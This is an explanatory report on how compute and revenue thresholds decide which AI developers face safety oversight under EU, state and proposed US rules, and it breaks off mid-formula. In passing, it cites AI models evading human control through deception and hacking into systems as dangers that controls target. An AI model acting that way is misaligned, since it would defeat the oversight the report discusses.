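# How designation categories and compute thresholds shape which AI developers face safety oversight

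## What is a designation, and why draw a line around some AI developers?

In AI regulation, a designation is any act or rule that places a company or an AI model in a category with special duties. These categories include "frontier developer" and "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Most of the duties concern large-scale harm, and they include testing a model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. Developers outside the category have lighter duties or none. Lawmakers usually set the boundary by how much computing power was used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union's AI Act and ten times higher, at 10^26, in California's SB 53 (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

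A separate category for the most advanced AI systems has wide support, but there is much less agreement about who it should cover. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the legal research group LawAI, counts the category among the few concrete proposals on which industry and government mostly agree, though they use different names for it.

### Formulas, decisions and lists

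A formula is the simplest way to designate developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, describes the general form, in which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. A compute threshold is one such formula, and it is attractive because a developer can work out for itself whether it crosses the threshold, often before the model exists.

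Designation can also rest on the decision of an official with legal authority, who weighs several considerations and then names a firm or a model. The EU has this route alongside its formula. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk based on factors such as its training data and number of users, even if the model falls below 10^25 operations. A provider above that threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. In the United States, the advocacy group ARI says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models using unspecified criteria. If ARI is right, a developer there cannot predict whether officials will single out its model.

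Finally, a firm's treatment can depend on whether its name appears on a list, such as the signatories of a code. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign an approved code of practice, but the Commission supervises them differently. For signatories, it focuses enforcement on whether they keep to the code. Companies that don't sign must explain by other means how they comply, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A provider whose models pose no systemic risk may also sign up to the commitments written for providers whose models do, so the list can include companies that the formula does not cover.

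Legislators must also choose whether to test the model or the company. The EU's 10^25 threshold applies to a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would rather test the company, for example by whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, because many of the dangers do not come from any one model. A firm might let a rival state steal an important algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. They also expect the set of companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would need to update the rules less often.

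*The California Report* cautions against the usual company tests, which rely on headcount or similar measures of size. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built influential models while it was small, and OpenAI and Anthropic may also look small by headcount, while a giant from another industry that is only trying out AI would be covered. A test based on AI spending avoids the last problem because it ignores the rest of the business, but it would still miss a newcomer that spends little and builds capable models. California's law combines a model test with a company test. It sets a compute threshold for models and adds a further tier for developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

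### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. People often confuse this total with the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would take a week to reach the EU's threshold.

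For most language models there is a shortcut that needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first processes the token in a forward pass, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that the backward pass involves two calculations, each of which takes about as much compute as the forward pass. The total is therefore three times the two operations in the forward pass, or six.

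Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This amount of compute is more than three times the EU's line and a little over a third of California's, so the model falls in the EU's category but not in California's. With the same number of parameters, the developer would cross California's line by training on about 42 trillion tokens and would drop below the EU's at about 4 trillion. Meta's Llama 3.1 is very close to this example, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens according to *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts Llama 3.1's main training run at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

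The European Commission offers this shortcut only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters at a time. For these, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only the active parameters. That choice can determine whether a model reaches the EU's threshold. Counted this way, a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would come to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP when trained on 15 trillion tokens, less than half the threshold.

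A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. That share is often a guess. Training Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples, this gives about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 1.5 times the shortcut's estimate. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts any method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. These differences matter little for a model far from a threshold, but they could determine which side a model near one falls on.

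People also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge amount of general data. They argue that later refinements use little compute by comparison and that developers make them too often to keep measuring. The AI Act instead counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

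Training compute totals can leave out distillation and inference compute. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability for far less compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's provider does not have to count the compute that trained the larger one. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses when it answers, rather than during training. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed it. Inference compute became a problem for thresholds in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it replies. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, while its training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training*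 (2026) still considers thresholds useful for pre-screening models at the training stage, but not for governing them afterwards.

### Why regulators want a line at all

One reason to draw a line is that regulators have limited staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators' time and technical competence to stay scarce for years, even with unlimited funding, and think that spreading them thinly would be a serious mistake. Erben and colleagues suggest aiming compute thresholds at the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because a regulator can properly examine only a limited number.

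Legislators also want to spare small firms, as they often do outside AI. *The California Report* gives the example of American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue, which fall below a federal labour law's coverage test and so are exempt from its record-keeping rules. A compute threshold spares some small AI developers without a separate exemption, because compute costs money. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point about models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented computing and one of 10^25 about $7 million, using prices they admit are optimistic. At those prices, a threshold of 10^26 is high enough to exempt nearly every university and start-up, but a threshold of 10^25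 is not.

Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the fullest defence of why regulators should measure compute rather than something else. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate. Developers can estimate it before training begins, because they plan large runs carefully. Outsiders could check it, because the companies that rent out computing power can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model or its data. Compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, by which models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, and models that make fewer errors tend to be able to do more.

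Tests of what a model can do measure danger more directly than compute does, but nobody can run them in full until the model exists, which is too late to ask for precautions during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if finding a dangerous ability brought a developer under regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for one.

So far, outsiders can check compute mainly in principle. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the US nor the UK has set up an independent technical means of verifying the figures that developers report. The case for using compute depends most on its correlation with capability, which Heim and Koessler themselves call perhaps the most controversial part. They describe more compute going with lower error, lower error with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk, but each of these correlations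 is loose. The overall relationship has probably weakened since they wrote. In 2024 they said that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. A year later Erben and colleagues reported that DeepSeek had put about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into post-training, with a disproportionate gain in reasoning, and concluded that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened.

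Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an "initial filter," a conclusion modest enough to withstand much of this criticism. Crossing the threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator and examine its model closely. The results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs, apart from a few precautions in the meantime. As a general rule, they propose that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be, which would limit the damage done by a bad proxy.

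### What "frontier AI" was supposed to mean

A compute threshold is a proxy for some other property of a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most influential attempt to define that property. It defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception.

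This definition covers models that *could* have such abilities as well as models that do, because most of the proposed precautions apply before anyone knows whether a model has them. It leaves out narrow systems, such as a program that designs toxic molecules, however dangerous, because more targeted laws are considered a better fit.

Anderljung and colleagues did not think their definition was precise enough for a statute, so they looked for one that was in an appendix. They warned that the frontier is a "dynamic category". Models with a given ability may leave the category if society learns to defend itself against that ability, while more efficient algorithms can bring more models in by letting developers reach the same ability with less compute. They considered a plain compute threshold, with 10^26 FLOP as an example. It would be simple and objective, but increasingly capable models would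 fall below it as algorithms improved. They also considered regulating only models that exceed the best model already shown to be safe. That standard would update itself, but a regulator would have to judge whether a new model is likely to outperform an old one, and a better dataset or algorithm can make that forecast wrong. They concluded that none of the approaches seemed fully satisfying.

### How a line can go wrong

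Risk increases gradually, so some error is certain wherever a threshold is set. A category is over-inclusive when it covers developers who pose little of the relevant risk, and under-inclusive when it leaves out developers who do pose it. Lowering a compute threshold makes the category more over-inclusive, and raising it makes the category more under-inclusive. Anderljung and colleagues expected any definition of frontier AI to err towards covering too much, so they wanted clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous.

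These errors would be tolerable if they were random and regulators corrected them promptly. There are three reasons to fear that the errors are not random and that regulators do not correct them promptly.

One risk is entrenchment, meaning that the category may help to keep itself and its members in place after the reasons for it have gone. Anderljung and colleagues worried that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, and that regulators who depend on those companies for expertise would come to favour them. Legal definitions can also become entrenched. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed. The government had to update the threshold six times within a decade but kept speed as the measure, and the controls still became less and less effective.

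Another problem is that developers can game a threshold. There are many possible rules for counting compute, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to use that freedom to keep models just under the line. Regulators would then audit training practices to catch them, which would burden both sides without a matching gain in safety. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker, and so less risky, model. That argument holds only while the methods stay the same, and distillation is one way to change them.

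Finally, a line may turn scrutiny away from risky developers outside it. A regulator that assigns its few experts to the designated companies has fewer left to monitor anyone else. Scrutiny can also miss models from a closely watched company. Alongside o1, OpenAI released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 compute threshold that California's legislature was considering at the time.

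## Which AI developers do today's rules single out?

As of December 2026, four statutes place special duties on developers of the most capable AI models: the EU's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado's essay for the Center for Data Innovation, compares them. At the federal level, the United States has an executive order from June 2026, a voluntary accord from September, and several competing bills in Congress, but no statute of this kind.

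| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | Main duties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | A general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP | The provider counts and notifies; the Commission rules on objections and can designate models itself | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Binding EU law |
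| California SB 53 | A model above 10^26 FLOP; a higher tier for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The developer applies the formula | Both tiers: transparency reports and incident reports. Higher tier: a public safety framework | State law, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | The developer applies the formula | Close to California's, with faster incident reports and ownership filings | Enacted state law |
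| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | The developer applies the formula | Close to New York's, with independent audits for the higher tier | Enacted state law |
| Executive Order 14409 | Performance on a classified cybersecurity benchmark | The director of the National Security Agency | None compulsory; developers may give the government early access | Binds federal agencies only |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | A company's signature | Each company | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | Voluntary |

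### The EU's two tiers

The EU's category depends on what a model can do, and compute only creates a presumption that a model qualifies. Maldonado points out that the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so what counts as high-impact changes as the field advances, while the 10^25 compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. The same comparison determines whether a provider above the threshold can rebut the presumption.

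The EU also has a broader category, "general-purpose" models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model generally falls into this category if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Crossing the 10^25 threshold therefore adds more duties for an open-source developer than for one that sells access, because the open-source developer takes on the documentation duties as well as the safety duties.

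The guidelines also treat a company that alters another's model as the provider of the altered model if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot know or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it is not. Most fine-tuning falls below these thresholds, and the largest models are the hardest to become responsible for. A company that alters a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP can use up to 10^26 FLOP on the change, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, without becoming the provider.

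### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York and Illinois now use the same definition of a frontier model, which legislators largely copied from California's text. The governor of Illinois had not yet signed that state's bill when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three states' legislation, but Maldonado counts it as enacted.

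All three laws have two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, regardless of revenue. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and, when they release a new frontier model, publish a transparency report with details such as its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A *large* frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates. It must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it protects the model's weights (the parameters needed to run a copy). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks as the core of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models, but the three state laws require them only from large frontier developers.

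The duties differ in detail. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep filings on their ownership up to date, and Illinois alone requires them to hire independent auditors.

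Maldonado reports that New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and included a test based on whether the training compute cost at least $100 million. The amendments of March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. The original act could have covered a company that distils a frontier model, but the amended act covers such a company only if its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

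### A classified benchmark

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) singles out AI models by how good they are at cyber operations, rather than by compute or revenue. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring this ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

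Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building meets the standard. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose which partners get it early. These steps are voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release.

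The test measures how well a model can break into computers, regardless of its size, so a small model that is unusually good at this could qualify. The test measures no other danger, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer depends on officials to tell it where its model stands, and the order directs officials to share assessments "as appropriate".

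It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. ARI complains that the administration regularly blocks releases on unspecified criteria, which is hard to reconcile with the order's text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) gives a similar account, describing a Senate bill that would require approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. If both accounts are right, the designation that matters most in the United States is informal, and the order's definition of a covered frontier model is a poor guide to who receives it.

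### Six signatures

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities applies to the companies that signed it on 29 September 2026. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed alongside Trump, as did Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). News reports therefore name the sixth signatory as either xAI or SpaceX.

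The companies promised to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the findings. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, and the staff responsible should have enough power to stop models from hacking into systems.

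The September text had no dates, but the six companies agreed to some after a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board review is less firm. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

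Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House did not announce any way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. They interviewed Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the year's hacking incidents.

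The accord's main weakness in determining who faces oversight is that it has no criterion for inclusion. The list includes Nvidia, which is best known for making chips, but omits Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. A company that overtakes all six next year would have no obligation to join, and one that stops building advanced models would have no obvious way to leave. These gaps matter little while the accord is only a promise, but its text raises the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time". Legislators would then have to decide whether duties designed for these six companies suit any others.

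### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It uses the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP and, as ArcaMax reported, their $500 million annual revenue threshold for large developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft covers ordinary frontier developers only if their gross revenue exceeds $50 million, whereas the state laws set no minimum for that tier. The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. A developer above the compute threshold but below $50 million in revenue could therefore lose its state duties without acquiring federal ones.

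The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party, and records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. It keeps 10^26 FLOP as the way into the category. As the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explains, the count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification. Above that it has two further tiers, which depend on money in a new way:

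| Tier in the July bill | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

To enter a tier, a company and its affiliates must together meet both figures in that tier's row. The company checks this on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing developer could move up within weeks. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. For very large developers, a government-licensed organisation would also assess whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The audit would not establish this, since a developer can fully follow a weak framework.

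The spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their AI research budgets. They would have used budgets instead of a compute test, but the bill requires both. The bill would therefore not cover a company that spends $20 billion on dozens of models, each trained with just under 10^26 FLOP. The revenue test also weakens the spending test by excluding companies that spend heavily before they have anything to sell.

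Members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals by early December. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs joined Republican Celeste Maloy in a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before release. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, and would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

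The definition of a frontier developer matters more as these powers grow. A company wrongly included in California's category has to write some reports, but a licensing regime might prevent it from releasing its product. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE outline refers to "frontier labs" without giving a compute or revenue figure (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

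Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three would override stronger state laws, so developers could end up in a federal category and several state ones at once. The July version of FRONTIER, by contrast, would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act.

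### Four developers put to the test

Four hypothetical developers, all offering their models in the EU and the three states, show how much these categories differ.

- Developer A trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $20 billion a year.
- Developer B trained a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, released its weights for anyone to download, and earns $100 million a year.
- Developer C trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has no revenue.
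- Developer D took B's model and modified it with another 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk category | In | In | In | Out |
| California, New York and Illinois | In, higher tier | Out | In, lower tier | Out |
| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on the benchmark | Depends on the benchmark | Depends on the benchmark | Depends on the benchmark |
| Joint Commitment | Only if it signs | Only if it signs | Only if it signs | Only if it signs |
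| Great American AI Act draft | In, higher tier | Out | Out | Out |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In, tier depends on spending | Out | In, lowest tier | Out |

A is the developer that legislators had in mind, and every compute threshold covers it. Only its tier under the FRONTIER Act is uncertain. Its revenue is far above the $5 billion minimum, but it would also need to have spent $1 billion on AI development in three years to count as large, and $10 billion to count as very large. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, its training run would have cost about $350 million. A rich company from another industry that trained this one model and did little other AI work could therefore stay in the lowest tier, and the bill would not require it to publish a framework.

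B has the full set of systemic-risk duties in Europe and none under the American compute tests, because its training compute is four times the EU's threshold and two-fifths of the American one. Its revenue doesn't affect either result. B could argue to the Commission that its model is well behind the most advanced ones of 2026, since it used about as much compute as Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. If the Commission agreed, B would drop to the EU's general tier and could use the open-source exemption. If B had used its compute much more efficiently than Meta did, the argument would be harder to win, and a more capable model would fall below the American thresholds.

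If B's next model took three times as much compute as its current one, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, B would become a frontier developer in all three US states and under both bills. It would still earn too little to count as a large one in those states or under the Great American AI Act draft. It has enough revenue for the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but would be in that tier only if it had also spent $1 billion.

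The American rules differ most in how they treat C. The three states require it to publish a transparency report when it releases its model and to report critical incidents, but not to have a safety framework or, in Illinois, an auditor. The Great American AI Act draft would not cover it. The FRONTIER Act would keep it in the lowest tier because it has no revenue, even if it had raised $5 billion from investors and spent all of it on AI.

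Revenue tests are meant to spare small firms, but they would also exempt C, which has no customers. C's training run would have cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, and a lack of customers would not make its model safer. A test based on spending alone would fit the purpose better, because it would still exempt developers with little money.

If C never released its model, it could fall outside the EU's duties, which apply to providers who put a model on the European market. In California it would still be a frontier developer, because that status begins with training. It would still have to report incidents, but it would not have to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins with release.

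D falls well outside every compute-based category. To become the provider of the modified model in the EU, it would have to use more than a third of B's 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10^25. It used 10^24, less than a thirteenth of that. If D didn't know how much compute B had used, the fallback threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24, still more than three times what D used. The American tests add B's and D's compute together, which gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of the threshold.

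The result is less certain if D modifies C's model instead. The July FRONTIER Act counts the original training run towards the total, which is then 2.01 × 10^26 FLOP. The Act could mean that D has "trained" a frontier model and is a frontier developer, although it supplied only 0.5% of the compute. It could also mean that a developer must itself have used more than 10^26 FLOP. D clearly falls below the EU's threshold, because it used far less than a third of C's compute (about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP).

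D could use its 10^24 FLOP, 2.5% of the original training compute, to make B's model much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Of the instruments in force, only the executive order has a test that could single D out for this, and D could still decline to show the government its model.

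## Why do official categories outlast the reasons for them?

Most of the rules that single out AI developers date from 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they will outlast the reasons for them. Medical diagnoses, rankings and some other classifications are older, and scholars in several fields have asked why some of them last. They give different explanations, some with stronger evidence than others.

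### How people stop noticing a category

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classifications that people use at work every day. One of their main cases is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list that health authorities around the world use to record illnesses and causes of death. The first edition had about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets then in use.

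In their account, a category usually starts with an argument about where to draw the boundaries. One side wins or the parties compromise, and officials build the result into forms, software and equipment. Records of the argument go into an archive, if anyone keeps them. Later users see only a form with a box to fill in, and have no reason to think the box could have been different.

Official categories outlast the reasons for them because other arrangements come to depend on them. Bowker and Star borrow an example from the sociologist Howard Becker, who noticed that concerts last about three hours. Ticket takers, parking attendants, unions and theatre owners all plan around that length. A composer can write an eight-hour piece, but whoever stages it has to rearrange everything else. Such performances are therefore rare, and the convention survives even if nobody thinks three hours is the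 right length for music.

People may also keep using categories they openly reject. Psychoanalysts disagreed in principle with the biomedical approach of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of mental disorders. But they needed its labels to get paid by insurers, and they came to use them as shorthand among themselves. Bowker and Star describe an academic whose insurance covered several therapy sessions a year. Each year she and her analyst discussed which diagnosis to report. It had to look serious and long-term, but not harm her career if it leaked. They chose obsessive-compulsive disorder because they thought no university would hold it against an academic, and any count of diagnoses from insurance claims would have included it.

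Bowker and Star also describe a stronger effect, convergence, in which institutions change the world until it matches a classification. If doctors record only the physical signs of mental illness and offer only physical treatments, their records can show schizophrenia only as a chemical imbalance, because nobody has collected the data that might support another explanation. A regulator could do something similar by requiring incident reports only from designated companies. Its files would then suggest that those companies cause all the incidents.

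These case studies show convincingly how a category can become hard to see and hard to change. Bowker and Star chose classifications with rich histories and did not compare them with a sample of categories that people dropped, so the studies do not show how often this happens.

### Labels that change the people who carry them

In *Kinds of People* (2007), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes a "looping effect", in which people change in response to a classification and the classification then has to change to fit them.

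Hacking's easiest example is multiple personality. Around 1970 there were a few sensational cases, and a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it. More and more unhappy people then developed the symptoms their doctors expected. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was seventeen. Psychiatrists added this to the standard description of the disorder, and therapists began to encourage more personalities to emerge. The experts also decided that the cause was sexual abuse in early childhood, which patients had forgotten, and patients who learned of this theory then recovered such memories. In 1983 Hacking was confident that there would never be bars for people with split personalities, as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

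Hacking lists five things that interact when a classification changes people: the classification, the people in it, institutions, experts, and what the experts and the public believe they know. The name "multiple personality" could not have changed people on its own. The diagnosis also had clinics, a professional society, training weekends for therapists and television talk shows. By the same reasoning, an AI category that comes with auditors, specialist staff and regular filings is more likely to change companies than one that exists only in a definition.

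Looping can happen even when the condition is real. Hacking thought that autism almost certainly had biological causes, and that autistic children existed long before the psychiatrist Leo Kanner introduced the diagnosis in 1943. Some of the children who received it grew into adults with full command of language and a few lasting eccentricities, and this changed what experts meant by autism. Other adults who had never been diagnosed then recognised themselves in the new description, and the group grew quickly. Schools contributed too, because their criteria for assigning children to special services helped to define who counted as autistic.

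Hacking's example of body weight is closer to a compute threshold, because both draw a line on a continuous scale. In 1998 the World Health Organization defined people as overweight if their body mass index was over 25 and obese if it was over 30. Hacking reports that obesity affects life expectancy, but that being merely overweight has no important effect on it, although it is associated with various risk factors. The two round numbers nevertheless created two named groups for doctors to advise and drug companies to sell to.

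Organisations react to classification as well. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined how American law schools responded to the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. Part of a school's score came from a survey of its reputation among academics and lawyers. Few respondents knew much about most schools, so they could rely on earlier rankings, and a school's old position helped determine its new one. Schools also spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores, because those scores counted towards the ranking. Some moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes that the ranking left out, or gave their own graduates temporary jobs to improve their employment figures.

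The law schools show that whole institutions will reorganise themselves around a public measure. But every school wanted to rise in the rankings, whereas not every company will want a legal designation. A company that gains prestige or customers from a designation may try to keep it, while one that sees only the cost of compliance will try to get out. Looping therefore predicts that designated firms will change, but not in which direction.

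### Firms that analysts could not place

In *The Categorical Imperative* (1999), the sociologist Ezra Zuckerman used the stock market to try to measure how much fitting into a category is worth to a company. He treated companies as products, industries as product categories and Wall Street's securities analysts as critics. He reasoned that if the analysts who follow an industry ignore a company that belongs to it, investors do not recognise the company as part of that industry, and demand for its shares is weaker.

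Zuckerman studied American firms from 1985 to 1994 and found that a firm's shares traded at a discount when the analysts who followed its industries didn't cover it. That would give a company a financial reason to reshape itself around a category that analysts recognise, even if another structure suited its business better.

The finding has not held up well. In *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, Goldfarb and Yan (2021) repeated the analysis with help from data that Zuckerman shared, but could not reproduce two of its three sets of results. They traced the discrepancy to a coding error in the original and to differences between analyst datasets. They also tried a wide range of plausible assumptions and a later period, and the results were not robust. They concluded that there was too little evidence to advise companies to manage which analysts cover them.

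The size of the original discount therefore doesn't tell us how much a category is worth. Zuckerman's theory may still be right, since a failed replication removes evidence for an effect but doesn't prove there is none. But anyone who argues that investors reward AI companies for having an official label needs direct evidence about AI companies.

### Why an early choice becomes expensive to reverse

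A category can also last because it is too hard to replace. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) explains this using increasing returns, an idea from economics. When returns are increasing, each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because the benefits of staying grow relative to those of switching.

He illustrates the logic with a large urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. With r red balls and b black ones, the chance of drawing red is

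r / (r + b)

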